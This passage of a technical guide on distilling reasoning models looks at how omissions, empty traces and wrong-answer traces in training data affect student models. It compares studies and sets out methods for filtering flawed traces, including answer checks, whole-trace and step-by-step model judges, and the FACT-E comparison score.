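Narrow training doesn't always have this effect. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), IFEval accuracy was 82.5% before self-distillation and between 80.5% and 83.8% after training on three different tasks.

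The best evidence that students inherit omissions comes from the list-scoring experiment in *ErrOPD*. Each prompt asked for the last item on the list, but the training text left it out, and students learned to omit it about as often as their teachers did.

A builder can separate the two causes by training a student on each of three small datasets. The first pairs prompts that contain a requirement with traces that omit it, the second pairs the same prompts with traces that meet it, and the third uses prompts without the requirement. If the student trained on the first set meets the requirement less often than the student trained on the second, it has learned the omission from the traces. If the student trained on the third set meets it less often than the original model, fine-tuning has weakened the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

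Fine-tuning on traces that follow instructions makes a student model's own traces follow them more often, but still far less often than the training traces do. Kwon and colleagues edited traces written by GPT-OSS-20B to follow instructions, using a program for simple changes such as capital letters and GPT-4o for translation and shortening. They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the edited traces, 95% of which complied.

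| Training examples | Traces that follow the instruction | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

Compliance with the capital-letters instruction rose from zero to 35% after the first 238 examples, so the model learned something from the edited traces. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting on prompts unlike the test questions. Their editing may also have contributed, because they cut some traces short to meet a word limit, which can remove the reasoning that led to the answer. The experiment had no comparison group trained on unedited traces, so it can't separate these explanations.

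The experiment also measured instructions about the trace only. It leaves open whether obedient traces would make the student's answers more complete.

### When the whole trace is missing

The most extreme omission is a training example with no trace at all. Many datasets contain only questions and answers, and a builder may use one to teach a reasoning model a new subject. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* tested this with four reasoning models and 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included short explanations but no separate traces.

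The researchers counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. Invalid traces were missing, truncated or empty (nothing between the markers). A valid trace could still be wrong. The researchers also measured accuracy among only the responses with valid traces and called this measure Rpass@1.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's results in percent on 256 questions from each test. The "empty trace" row uses the model's default format for examples without reasoning.

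| Training text | Chemistry: valid traces | Chemistry: right answers | GSM8K: valid traces | GSM8K: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0 | 28.9 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
| Empty trace, then answer | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| Answer with no trace markers | 0.0 | 52.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty trace, excluded from the loss | 81.4 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| Empty trace and prompt, both excluded | 83.0 | 45.1 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
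| Traces from GPT-5-mini | 99.2 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 96.7 |

A builder who checked only the chemistry answers would see a large improvement and miss that the model had stopped reasoning in the expected format. It stopped because the training loss included the empty trace, so the model learned to imitate it like any other text. Excluding the empty trace from the loss avoids training the model to reproduce it.

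On GSM8K, the model trained on empty traces was still right 98.4% of the time when it wrote a valid trace. The paper takes this to mean that the model had mostly stopped reasoning, not become worse at it. But the responses with empty traces, 21.7% of the total, were apparently almost as accurate. Another 18.2% had truncated traces and so no separate final answer. If all the truncated responses counted as wrong, those with empty traces were right about 93% of the time, and most of the lost accuracy came from the truncated responses.

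The best format depends on the model. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced valid traces in only 0.2% of chemistry responses after training without trace markers, but in 70.9% after training with empty traces. A builder who can't mask part of the loss should therefore try both formats on a small sample.

Adding a teacher's traces worked well for three of the four models, but the teacher, GPT-5-mini, did not produce a valid trace for every question. It produced one for 1,915 of the 2,674 questions on the first attempt and another 493 on the second, for a total of 2,408 (90.1%). The other 266 examples stayed in the training set without a trace.

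Qwen3-8B still wrote valid traces for 99.2% of chemistry questions after this training, but that doesn't show the gaps are harmless. The tests always took the model's most probable token, which can hide a pattern present in a tenth of the training data. Anyone who plans to sample from the student should drop the examples with empty traces or exclude those traces from the loss.

The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, did badly when trained on the teacher's traces. On GSM8K, the share of its traces that were valid fell from 99.6% to 21.9%, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 21.1%. In nearly all the failures, the model began a trace but did not finish it, although the teacher's traces had proper endings. Excluding the empty traces from the loss worked better, with 69.3% of the model's traces valid. The paper suggests that the model's earlier reinforcement learning may be involved, but does not test this.

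### A checklist of requirements

A builder can find omissions by checking each requirement separately:

1. Split the prompt into requirements with a yes-or-no test for each. "Give a reason and one limitation" becomes two. Add the builder's own instructions for the trace, and remove any that contradict each other.
2. Decide whether each requirement applies to the trace, the answer or both.
3. For each requirement on the answer, mark whether the trace mentions it and, separately, whether the answer meets it. For each requirement on the trace, mark whether the trace meets it.
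4. Report how often the examples meet each requirement and what share of examples meet all of them.

The sales example would look like this:

| Requirement | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write numbered steps | Unmet | Does not apply |
| Say whether there is a trend | Mentioned | Met |
| Give a reason | Mentioned | Met |
| Give one limitation | Mentioned | Unmet |
| Name the best month | Not mentioned | Unmet |

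Having separate columns for the trace and the answer helps with diagnosis. The limitation appears in the trace but not in the answer, so repeating the requirements just before the answer might help. The best month is missing from both, so the prompt may need to be clearer. If an answer meets a requirement that the trace never mentions, nothing is wrong.

Fu and colleagues use two scores for such a list. Let mᵢ be 1 if requirement *i* is met and 0 if not, for *n* requirements:

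Hard accuracy = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Soft accuracy = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

The sales example has a soft accuracy of 2/5, or 40%, and a hard accuracy of 0. The soft score gives credit for partial success, which makes it useful as a training reward. For example, *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models whose reinforcement learning rewarded the fraction of rubric items met. But reporting only the soft score can make a dataset look much more complete than it is.

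Suppose every prompt has five requirements and the teacher meets each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 77% of traces (0.95⁵) meet all five. In a set of 10,000 traces, about 2,260 would miss at least one requirement. For 95% of traces to be complete, the teacher would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

If failures aren't independent, the share of complete examples could be anywhere from 75%, if no trace has more than one failure, to 95%, if the same traces fail every requirement. Real failures can cluster strongly. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), 15 models given eight requirements met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying the averages would predict less than 0.1%. The difference arises partly because the average combines strong and weak models. A builder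 should therefore count complete examples directly instead of calculating their share from the separate rates.

The checker's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly marks 2% of met requirements as unmet, and these mistakes are independent, about 10% of examples that meet all five of their requirements will look incomplete. A program should check whatever it can count or match exactly, such as words, headings and commas. For requirements that need judgment, such as whether a stated limitation is real, a person should recheck a sample of the reported failures before the builder discards any traces.

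## Deciding how much to clean: what wrong traces do to answer accuracy

Many traces will fail a check for errors, drift and omissions. Removing them costs money and leaves less training text. For example, fewer than half of Qwen3-4B's 48,000 mathematics traces had right answers, so an answer filter required generating an average of 2.2 traces for each one it kept. That expense is harder to justify if a student trained on the rejected traces answers almost as well as one trained on the kept traces.

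Cleaning the traces often improves answer accuracy very little. The gain depends on how wrong the rejected traces are, and a builder may also care about things other than accuracy.

### Students trained only on wrong answers

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (October 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers fine-tuned four student models on the 22,222 traces with right answers and fresh copies of the same models on the 25,778 with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests and on three tests of general knowledge, science and programming.

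| Student | Mathematics: before | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces | Other tests: before | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

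Across these students and two versions of the training loss, training on wrong-answer traces gave 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy that training on right-answer traces gave. This somewhat overstates the effect of the wrong-answer traces, because it includes what the students could do before training. The untrained Llama model would already score 60% by the same measure. Counting only the improvement from training, wrong-answer traces gave 94.7% of the gain from right-answer traces overall, but only 79% for the Llama student in the table.

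The pattern held when the researchers changed the teacher and the subject. With Gemma3-12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% in mathematics after training on traces with right answers and 38.4% after training on traces with wrong answers. When the training questions were about science instead, it averaged 37.6% on tests outside mathematics with right-answer traces and 38.5% with wrong-answer traces.

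The main comparison favors the wrong-answer traces because there were 16% more of them and they came more often from hard problems. For example, a problem that the teacher solved in 2 of 16 attempts supplies 2 right traces and 14 wrong ones. Either difference could hide some of the harm the errors cause.

Wrong-answer traces helped most when right-answer traces were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% in mathematics when trained on 512 right-answer traces, and 26.4% when 2,560 wrong-answer traces were added. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew towards 5,120. A builder with a few hundred right-answer traces in a new subject may therefore benefit from keeping the wrong-answer ones.

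### Why wrong traces still help

The researchers' Behavioral Hypothesis is that student models mainly learn ways of working, such as splitting up a problem and finishing a derivation, and learn few new facts.

One of their examples is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. One wrong-answer trace uses this pattern and correctly writes out and cancels the terms, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A student model could still learn nearly everything useful about such problems from that trace.

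They also tested the students on their own training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training. It solved 34.6% after training on traces that all ended in wrong answers, and 36.4% after training on traces that ended in right answers. If it had mainly memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

In another experiment, they trained larger students only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight (444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base). The students improved about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems, although the selected problems gave them few new answers to learn.

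The best evidence for the hypothesis may be in the detailed results. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 16.0% of MATH problems in an average attempt, but it solved 80.4% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Training on right-answer traces raised these figures to 56.8% and 86.3%, and training on wrong-answer traces raised them to 54.2% and 87.3%. Most of the gain came from the model reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Some of it may come from simple habits, such as finishing the solution and stating an answer in the expected form.

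Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace explored this idea earlier in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024). They placed the reasoning after the answer in the training text and found that student models still benefited when the words of the reasoning were in random order.

There are two reasons to be careful about generalizing the hypothesis. First, the researchers acknowledge that many of the wrong-answer traces were near misses by a competent teacher. Second, three of the four students in the table were base models, which had not yet learned to answer questions consistently, so they could gain a lot from any orderly solution. Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well, lost 16 points on MATH-500 after training on answer-conditioned traces, even though all of those traces had right answers.

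### Wrong model-written traces against correct human ones

Chandra and colleagues compared wrong traces with correct solutions written by people. The teacher was Gemma-2-27B-IT and the student was Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the student's best accuracy during training, in percent.

| Test | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
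| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | None available | 16 | 36 |

Training on wrong model-written traces gave higher scores than training on correct human ones in all three possible comparisons. However, the two-point lead on MATH-500 is only ten problems, and taking the best score on the test set makes small differences even less reliable. Another student, Llama-3.1-8B, had a higher best score with wrong traces than with human ones (23% against 19%) but a lower average over all its runs (15% against 17%). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 53% of MATH-500 before training, did best with the human solutions.

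The lead on GSM8K is much larger, but the teacher made so few mistakes there that each training set had only 594 traces. The wrong-answer traces probably came from harder problems than the right-answer ones, which might explain why models trained on them did slightly better.

Chandra and colleagues argue that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write. To test this, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B student's 37% was also higher than the 34% it reached with the teacher's own right-answer traces.

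Closeness may be only part of the explanation. The student's perplexity was only about 3% lower on the paraphrases than on the human solutions. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also ends with a line giving the final answer in the form the prompt required, which the human solution lacks. Students trained on the paraphrases may therefore have learned to format their answers better. For a builder with good human solutions, it still makes sense to try paraphrasing them faithfully before replacing them.

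### How wrong is a wrong trace?

Countdown, the number-combining task, is the exception in the table. Training on right-answer traces gave more than twice the accuracy of training on wrong-answer ones. The gap was nearly the same for Llama-3.1-8B (38% against 21%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (34% against 18%).

The difference probably lies in what a wrong trace contains. In the product example above, the wrong trace still demonstrated the method. In Countdown, the whole task is to find a combination that reaches the target, so a failed trace has no successful search for the student to imitate. In one problem, the target is 57 and the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86. A right-answer trace found (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, while a wrong-answer trace finished with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. Training on wrong traces still gave higher accuracy than no training. The untrained Gemma-2-2B solved 6% of the problems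 with four examples in its prompt and none without them.

Chandra and colleagues also read a few traces by hand. Of ten Gemma-2-27B-IT traces with right answers, four had wrong reasoning, and of ten with wrong answers, six had only minor problems. For a Qwen teacher, the corresponding counts were two and seven.

In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The right answer is 9. One trace counted the same case three times, got 3 each time, and added them to get 9. Another correctly split the problem into three cases but miscalculated the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and got 15. A filter that checks only final answers keeps the first trace and rejects the second, even though the second used a sound method.

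Samples of ten are too small to give reliable rates, but the researchers' experiment with thoroughly flawed solutions, mixed with right-answer traces, supports the same point. One of these solutions was to a problem in which 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. It multiplied by the square root of 24, divided by the cube root of 4 and reported 9.26 lemons. (The answer is 3.)

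| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained model scored 12% with no examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed traces was worse than not training at all. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%. Every final answer in both sets was wrong, and both sets were about equally close to the student's own writing before training, so the 11-point difference between them must come mostly from the reasoning steps.

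The experiment behind the 97.7% result varied the correctness of the final answer, and most steps in a wrong-answer trace can still be right, so the result doesn't prove that correctness is unimportant. The experiments with static and dynamic noise showed that it also matters whether later steps inherit an error.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, reversed the arrangement by keeping the final answer correct in every training example and varying only whether the trace was correct. They used questions about a given text so that a program could write each trace in two steps, first naming the question type and then quoting the relevant fact. In the incorrect traces, both steps were wrong.

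The table shows the percentage of correct answers. CoTemp QA has questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has simple puzzles about short stories.

| Test and student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
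| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on incorrect traces answered more accurately than those trained on correct traces in three of the seven rows and less accurately in four, so correct traces don't guarantee better answers. But in five rows, students did best or nearly best with no traces, and correct traces lowered their accuracy. If a student doesn't need the trace to find the answer, errors in the trace can do little harm. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about problems that a student can solve only by working through them.

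The traces themselves got worse. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right type of question 47.1% of the time after correct traces and 20.4% after incorrect ones. It quoted the right fact 79.0% and 56.9% of the time. On bAbI, the students trained on incorrect traces never quoted the right facts. (MARCO was an odd exception, where they quoted the right passage more often than the students trained on correct traces.)

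One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The Llama-3.2-1B student trained on incorrect traces correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Its reasoning was that he had worked at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959. This response would score as correct on a test that checks only answers, but its explanation would confuse readers.

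Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. Their statistical test doesn't support that. It found no significant relationship, which doesn't prove there is none, and it covered only students trained on incorrect traces.

Cleaning traces for accuracy may not make them readable. The researchers had 100 people rate four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA, 25 per kind. On a five-point scale for helping the reader understand the conclusion, DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored 3.31 and short traces written by a program scored 4.86. Readers also found the long traces far more demanding (4.65 against 2.31). Yet the long traces produced the most accurate student models in every case except Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 had answered all those training questions correctly, so filtering out wrong answers would not have helped these readers.

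### Filters in working pipelines

The studies so far compare extremes. A builder usually has a mixture, and wants to know whether removing the bad part improves it.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* while building OpenThoughts3, an open training set of 1.2 million examples. DeepSeek-R1 generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. The researchers applied one filter at a time, took 31,600 of the examples that passed, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. As a baseline, they took 31,600 examples at random.

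No filter beat random selection. Students trained on the random half averaged 64.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 61.4% for students trained on answers that a GPT model had verified. That gap is a little more than twice its standard error. A likely cause is that verification removes answers to hard questions more often than answers to easy ones, though the GPT model's own mistakes may have contributed. Students trained on all 63,200 answers averaged 65.6%.

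For programming and science, the best filters were a text classifier and a rule that kept the longest answers. Neither checks whether an answer is right or did much better than keeping every answer. Guha and colleagues therefore left answer filtering out of the final recipe. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, against 42.9% for DeepSeek's model of the same size, which was distilled from filtered traces. The two models differ in their teacher, questions and amount of data, so the comparison shows that a strong student can be trained without answer filtering, but not that filtering is harmful.

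*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with reward models, which judge the answers of other models. The students learned from written comparisons of two answers, each ending in a verdict. The student scored 70.1% when trained on 9,000 comparisons whose verdicts were all correct, and 69.8% when trained on 9,000 unfiltered ones. About 87% of the teacher's original verdicts were correct, and the rewriting that followed raised this share slightly. The result therefore supports leaving the errors in when about one verdict in eight or ten is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the same holds when half are wrong.

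### When length or the teacher matters more

Correct traces can do more damage than wrong ones if the student is too small for them. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on long mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1, all verified as correct. After training on 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B had lost about 75% of its original accuracy. None of the wrong-answer sets described above caused a comparable loss.

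Larger models lost less accuracy and recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% after 8,000 traces but was well above 50% after 16,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its starting accuracy. After 220,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B, which started at 24%, had recovered only to 15%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was still at 11%, down from 14%.

Luo and colleagues think that small students learn the style of long reasoning before its substance. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection (such as "wait") rose from below 5% to about 75%, and those responses were around 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Longer responses give the model more chances to make a mistake. On simple arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy fell by 30%. On the competition tests, some of the loss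 could also come from responses that reached the 16,384-token limit before giving an answer.

A filter that cuts 16,000 long traces to 8,000 could therefore leave a student in the accuracy dip that it would have got past with the full set, even if every discarded trace was wrong.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* allows a rough comparison of how trace length and answer correctness affect accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 26.5% in mathematics after fine-tuning on ordinary right-answer traces from Qwen3-4B, but 20.9% after fine-tuning on long right-answer traces that the same teacher wrote in thinking mode. Long traces with wrong answers gave 20.4%. Length therefore lowered this student's average by over five points and wrong answers lowered it by another half point, although the sets may also have differed in size. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.8% to 46.5% with the long traces,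 and wrong answers lowered its average by about two points.

Choices unrelated to the traces' correctness can affect accuracy even more. Fine-tuned on a set of long traces with right answers, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.4% with the usual training loss and 17.0% with an alternative that gives less weight to unlikely tokens.

A less accurate teacher can also produce a better student. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests that Guha and colleagues used. Yet when the two models answered the same programming questions, the student trained on QwQ-32B's traces averaged 44.2% across all subjects, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's averaged 42.3%. That 1.9-point difference is larger than any gain the researchers got from answer filtering in mathematics.

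### When to pay for cleaning

The way to decide that takes the least compute is to train a small student on each of three sets: the cleaned traces, an equally large random sample of the uncleaned traces, and all the uncleaned traces. If the cleaned set produces a better student than the random sample, cleaning has improved the quality of the text. If it also produces a better student than the full set, the improvement outweighs the loss of the discarded text. The small student should resemble the final one, since long traces may affect a student with a tenth of the parameters very differently.

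The test also has to be large enough to detect the effect of filtering. If two students each attempt 500 problems once and score near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about three percentage points. Most of the filtering effects in this section are smaller than that, so a builder needs more problems or several attempts at each.

If people will use the reasoning, the builder should compare the students' steps as well as their answers, even when the students are equally accurate. A distilled medical model wrote more wrong steps even on the questions it still answered correctly.

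| Situation | Is cleaning likely to pay? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers matter, and most wrong traces are near misses | Unlikely | *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* |
| There are only a few hundred right-answer traces | Unlikely, if cleaning means discarding the others | *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* |
| A strong teacher is right most of the time, and its errors are scattered | Unlikely | Guha and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
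| A small student has a limited number of long traces | Unlikely; shorter traces or more data should come first | Luo and colleagues |
| The task is to find one exact solution, and a failed trace shows no working method | Likely | Chandra and colleagues, on Countdown |
| A quarter or more of the traces are flawed throughout | Likely | Chandra and colleagues, on MATH-500 |
| The same error or omission recurs across many traces | Likely | Krestnikov's false rules; the missing list items in *ErrOPD* |
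| The teacher saw the answer and reasoned towards it | Likely, but by writing new traces or cutting the early answer | The answer-conditioned experiments |
| People will read or reuse the reasoning | Likely, if the cleaning checks steps and not only answers | Bhambri and colleagues |

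## Finding flawed traces: answer filters, step judges and training weights

A builder who decides to clean the traces needs a way to tell flawed ones from sound ones. Some checks take almost no computing but test only a trace's form or final answer. Others examine every step and need dozens of model calls per trace. It makes sense to run the simpler checks first and the step-by-step checks only on the traces that pass.

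| Check | Cost per trace | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and repetition rules | Almost nothing | Missing answers, cut-off traces, loops | False statements in a well-formed trace |
| Answer filter | A comparison, sometimes a short model call | Errors and drift that change the answer | Flawed-but-correct traces, overconfident wording, omissions |
| Running code or checking a formal proof | Some computing time | Programs that fail tests, invalid proof steps | Faults in the explanation, a misread question |
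| Judge for the whole trace | 1 to 20 model calls | Any kind of error its prompt asks about | Errors the judge would make itself |
| Judge for each step | 7 to about 90 model calls | False steps and broken links between steps | Omissions, overconfidence |
| Student's loss | One pass through the student | Reasoning that does not lead to the answer | Errors the student finds plausible |

The student's loss costs less than a judge, but it comes last because it indicates unusual text, not errors.

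### Rules about form

For *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected responses from three teachers to the same 1.89 million prompts. They required each example to contain both reasoning and an answer, and filtered out any sequence of 20 tokens that occurred more than 20 times. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) also drop incomplete traces before any other check. Rules like these would catch the empty traces and endless loops described earlier.

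Tian and colleagues also removed responses with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. This catches garbled text, but it can miss fluent false statements and remove responses with unusual but correct steps. Average perplexity was not a reliable guide for choosing a teacher either. DeepSeek-R1's responses had a slightly lower average (2.9) than Qwen3-235B-A22B's (3.0), but the student trained on the Qwen3 responses did better on three of four tests.

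### Checking answers by type of task

An answer filter is simple when the answer is a number. Tian and colleagues' collection mixed different types of task, so they needed a different check for each type. Each check gave a score from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9.

- **Mathematics:** a program compared the answer with the gold answer, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled cases the program could not settle.
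- **Science:** the same small model rated how similar the two answers were.
- **Code:** the score was the share of up to 10 test cases that the program passed.
- **Instruction following:** the score was the share of requirements met, which a program checked with help from a larger model.
- **Conversation and general reasoning:** a reward model rated coherence, correctness and helpfulness.

The 0.9 pass mark is stricter for some tasks than for others. A program with 10 test cases can fail one and still pass. A response to a prompt with nine or fewer requirements has to meet all of them, since eight out of nine is only 0.89. This check is therefore good at catching omissions, as long as someone has listed the requirements. For conversation, another model assigns the score, so 0.9 only means that it rated the response highly.

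Tian and colleagues had each teacher try again until a response passed. This keeps hard prompts in the set, but it gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones, so the first accepted response would be wrong almost half the time. A limit on the number of attempts would avoid the worst cases.

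The three sets of traces passed the same checks but were not equally useful. On AIME 2025, students scored 72.2% with traces from AM-Thinking-v1 (the researchers' own model), 62.2% with Qwen3's and 52.8% with DeepSeek-R1's. The researchers trained no student on unfiltered traces, so the gain from the checks is unknown.

### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program tests what it does, which is better evidence that it is correct than its resemblance to a reference solution. But this checks only the inputs in the tests and not the explanation, so a trace can misdescribe an algorithm and still pass because its final code works.

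If the teacher writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify every step, not just the final answer. A proof with a flawed step cannot pass, even if its conclusion is correct. Errors can still enter when the teacher translates the question into that language. A teacher that turns "at least two" into "exactly two" can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, an error known as semantic drift. Most traces are in ordinary language, so few builders can rely on this check.

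### A judge for the whole trace

A person or a model has to read reasoning written in ordinary text to find a wrong step behind a right answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with OmniThought*, used a model for this in a set of more than two million traces on 708,000 problems. For mathematics and science, their validator receives the problem, the gold answer, the reasoning and the solution, and assesses the reasoning and the solution separately.

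The solution passes if it matches the gold answer. The reasoning has to meet four conditions:

1. The steps are coherent and sound.
2. They respect the problem's important constraints.
3. They contain no contradictions or unsupported leaps.
4. They can actually produce the proposed solution.

The third condition should catch the sales trace that adds an unsupported claim of steady costs and then switches to profit. The prompt has no question about overconfidence, so a builder who cares about it should add one.

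Cai and colleagues discard traces with wrong answers but keep those that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and label them as flawed. These traces can serve as examples of what to avoid in other kinds of training, but anyone using the dataset for supervised fine-tuning should first use the label to filter them out.

They also give each validated trace two scores from 0 to 9, which measure how suitable it is for a particular student. Cognitive difficulty depends on the methods in the trace, from elementary facts (0–1) to graduate-level abstraction (8–9). Reasoning verbosity combines a judge's rating R with the trace's length L:

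L_norm = 9 × log(L − L_min + 1) / log(L_max − L_min + 1)

Verbosity = round(0.5 × R + 0.5 × L_norm)

Here L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the set, in tokens. If they were 1 and 10,000, a trace of 1,000 tokens would have a length score of 6.75. If the judge rated it 3, its verbosity would be 5.

To test the scores, Cai and colleagues took 10,000 problems with at least four varied traces each and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one trace per problem. The average score on four tests was 41.2% with random traces, 46.2% when they selected for moderate verbosity, 48.3% when they selected for low to medium difficulty, and 49.6% with both. Much of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the student solved 11 of 30 problems instead of 5. The average gain on the other three tests was 4.5 points.

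The scores are imprecise. The judge, QwQ-32B, differed from human raters by about 1.2 points on average on both scales, while the target range for verbosity was only 3 to 5. That comparison does not measure how often the validator judges flawed reasoning correctly.

### Judging without a gold answer

Lee and Liang's method needs no gold answer. In their experiments, published in May 2026, a Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each question, judges them and trains on the ones it accepts. Each solution goes through three stages.

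1. **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution and infers the question. It then compares the inferred question with the original, which is a direct test for semantic drift.
2. **Factual errors.** The model looks for false facts, miscalculations, faulty logic and misleading explanations. The prompt tells it to accept a statement when unsure.
3. **Total correctness.** The model forms its own reference solution and compares the two. This prompt is much stricter and rejects partial answers or answers that lack detail, so it can catch some omissions.

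The model repeats every stage five times, and a single negative vote rejects the solution. The first stage takes two calls and each of the others takes one, so a solution that goes through every vote needs 20 calls. Eight solutions need up to 168 calls per question, including the eight calls that generate them.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's average score in percent on two tests per subject.

| Training set | Mathematics | Science | Code |
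|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.3 | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Unfiltered solutions | 51.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 |
| Solutions that passed a single correctness prompt, five votes | 54.2 | – | – |
| Solutions that passed all three stages, five votes each | 57.7 | 35.2 | 45.5 |

The three-stage filter therefore raised the average by 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points over the original model, and by 6.0, 2.3 and 5.8 points over unfiltered training. The abstract's larger figures, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, add the gains on two tests together.

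The mathematics result depends heavily on one score. The student trained with eight solutions and five votes scored 69.3% on AIME 2026. Students trained on filtered sets with other numbers of solutions and votes scored between 60.3% and 64.0%, and the student trained on the unfiltered set scored 62.3%. On the four mathematics tests that Lee and Liang used for validation, the three-stage filter was only about one point better than no filter. The code results are more consistent. Unfiltered training made the model worse, and all nine filtered sets led to a higher average score than the unfiltered set.

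Keeping more accepted solutions did not help either. Keeping one per question gave the 8.4-point gain in mathematics, while keeping all of them gave a gain of 4.9 points. Easy questions probably have more accepted solutions, so keeping them all gives those questions more weight. A builder can avoid this by limiting the number of solutions kept per question.

### Deliberate errors as a test of each step

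A judge may approve a fluent trace because the text looks familiar, especially if the judge wrote it. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to reduce this bias by asking the judge for a comparison instead of a rating. They cut a trace after a given step, have a model rewrite the rest with a deliberate error, and ask the judge to choose the better of the original and the rewritten continuation.

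There are five kinds of deliberate error: a wrong operation, a swapped concept, an invalid generalization, steps in the wrong order and a contradiction. In one example, the original trace finds the sine of an angle by dividing the opposite side by the hypotenuse. The altered version divides by the wrong side and gives a length of 10 instead of √51.

For a trace with L steps and a set E of error types, the faithfulness score is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

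F = (1 / (|E| × (L − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[original preferred at cut *i* over error *j*]

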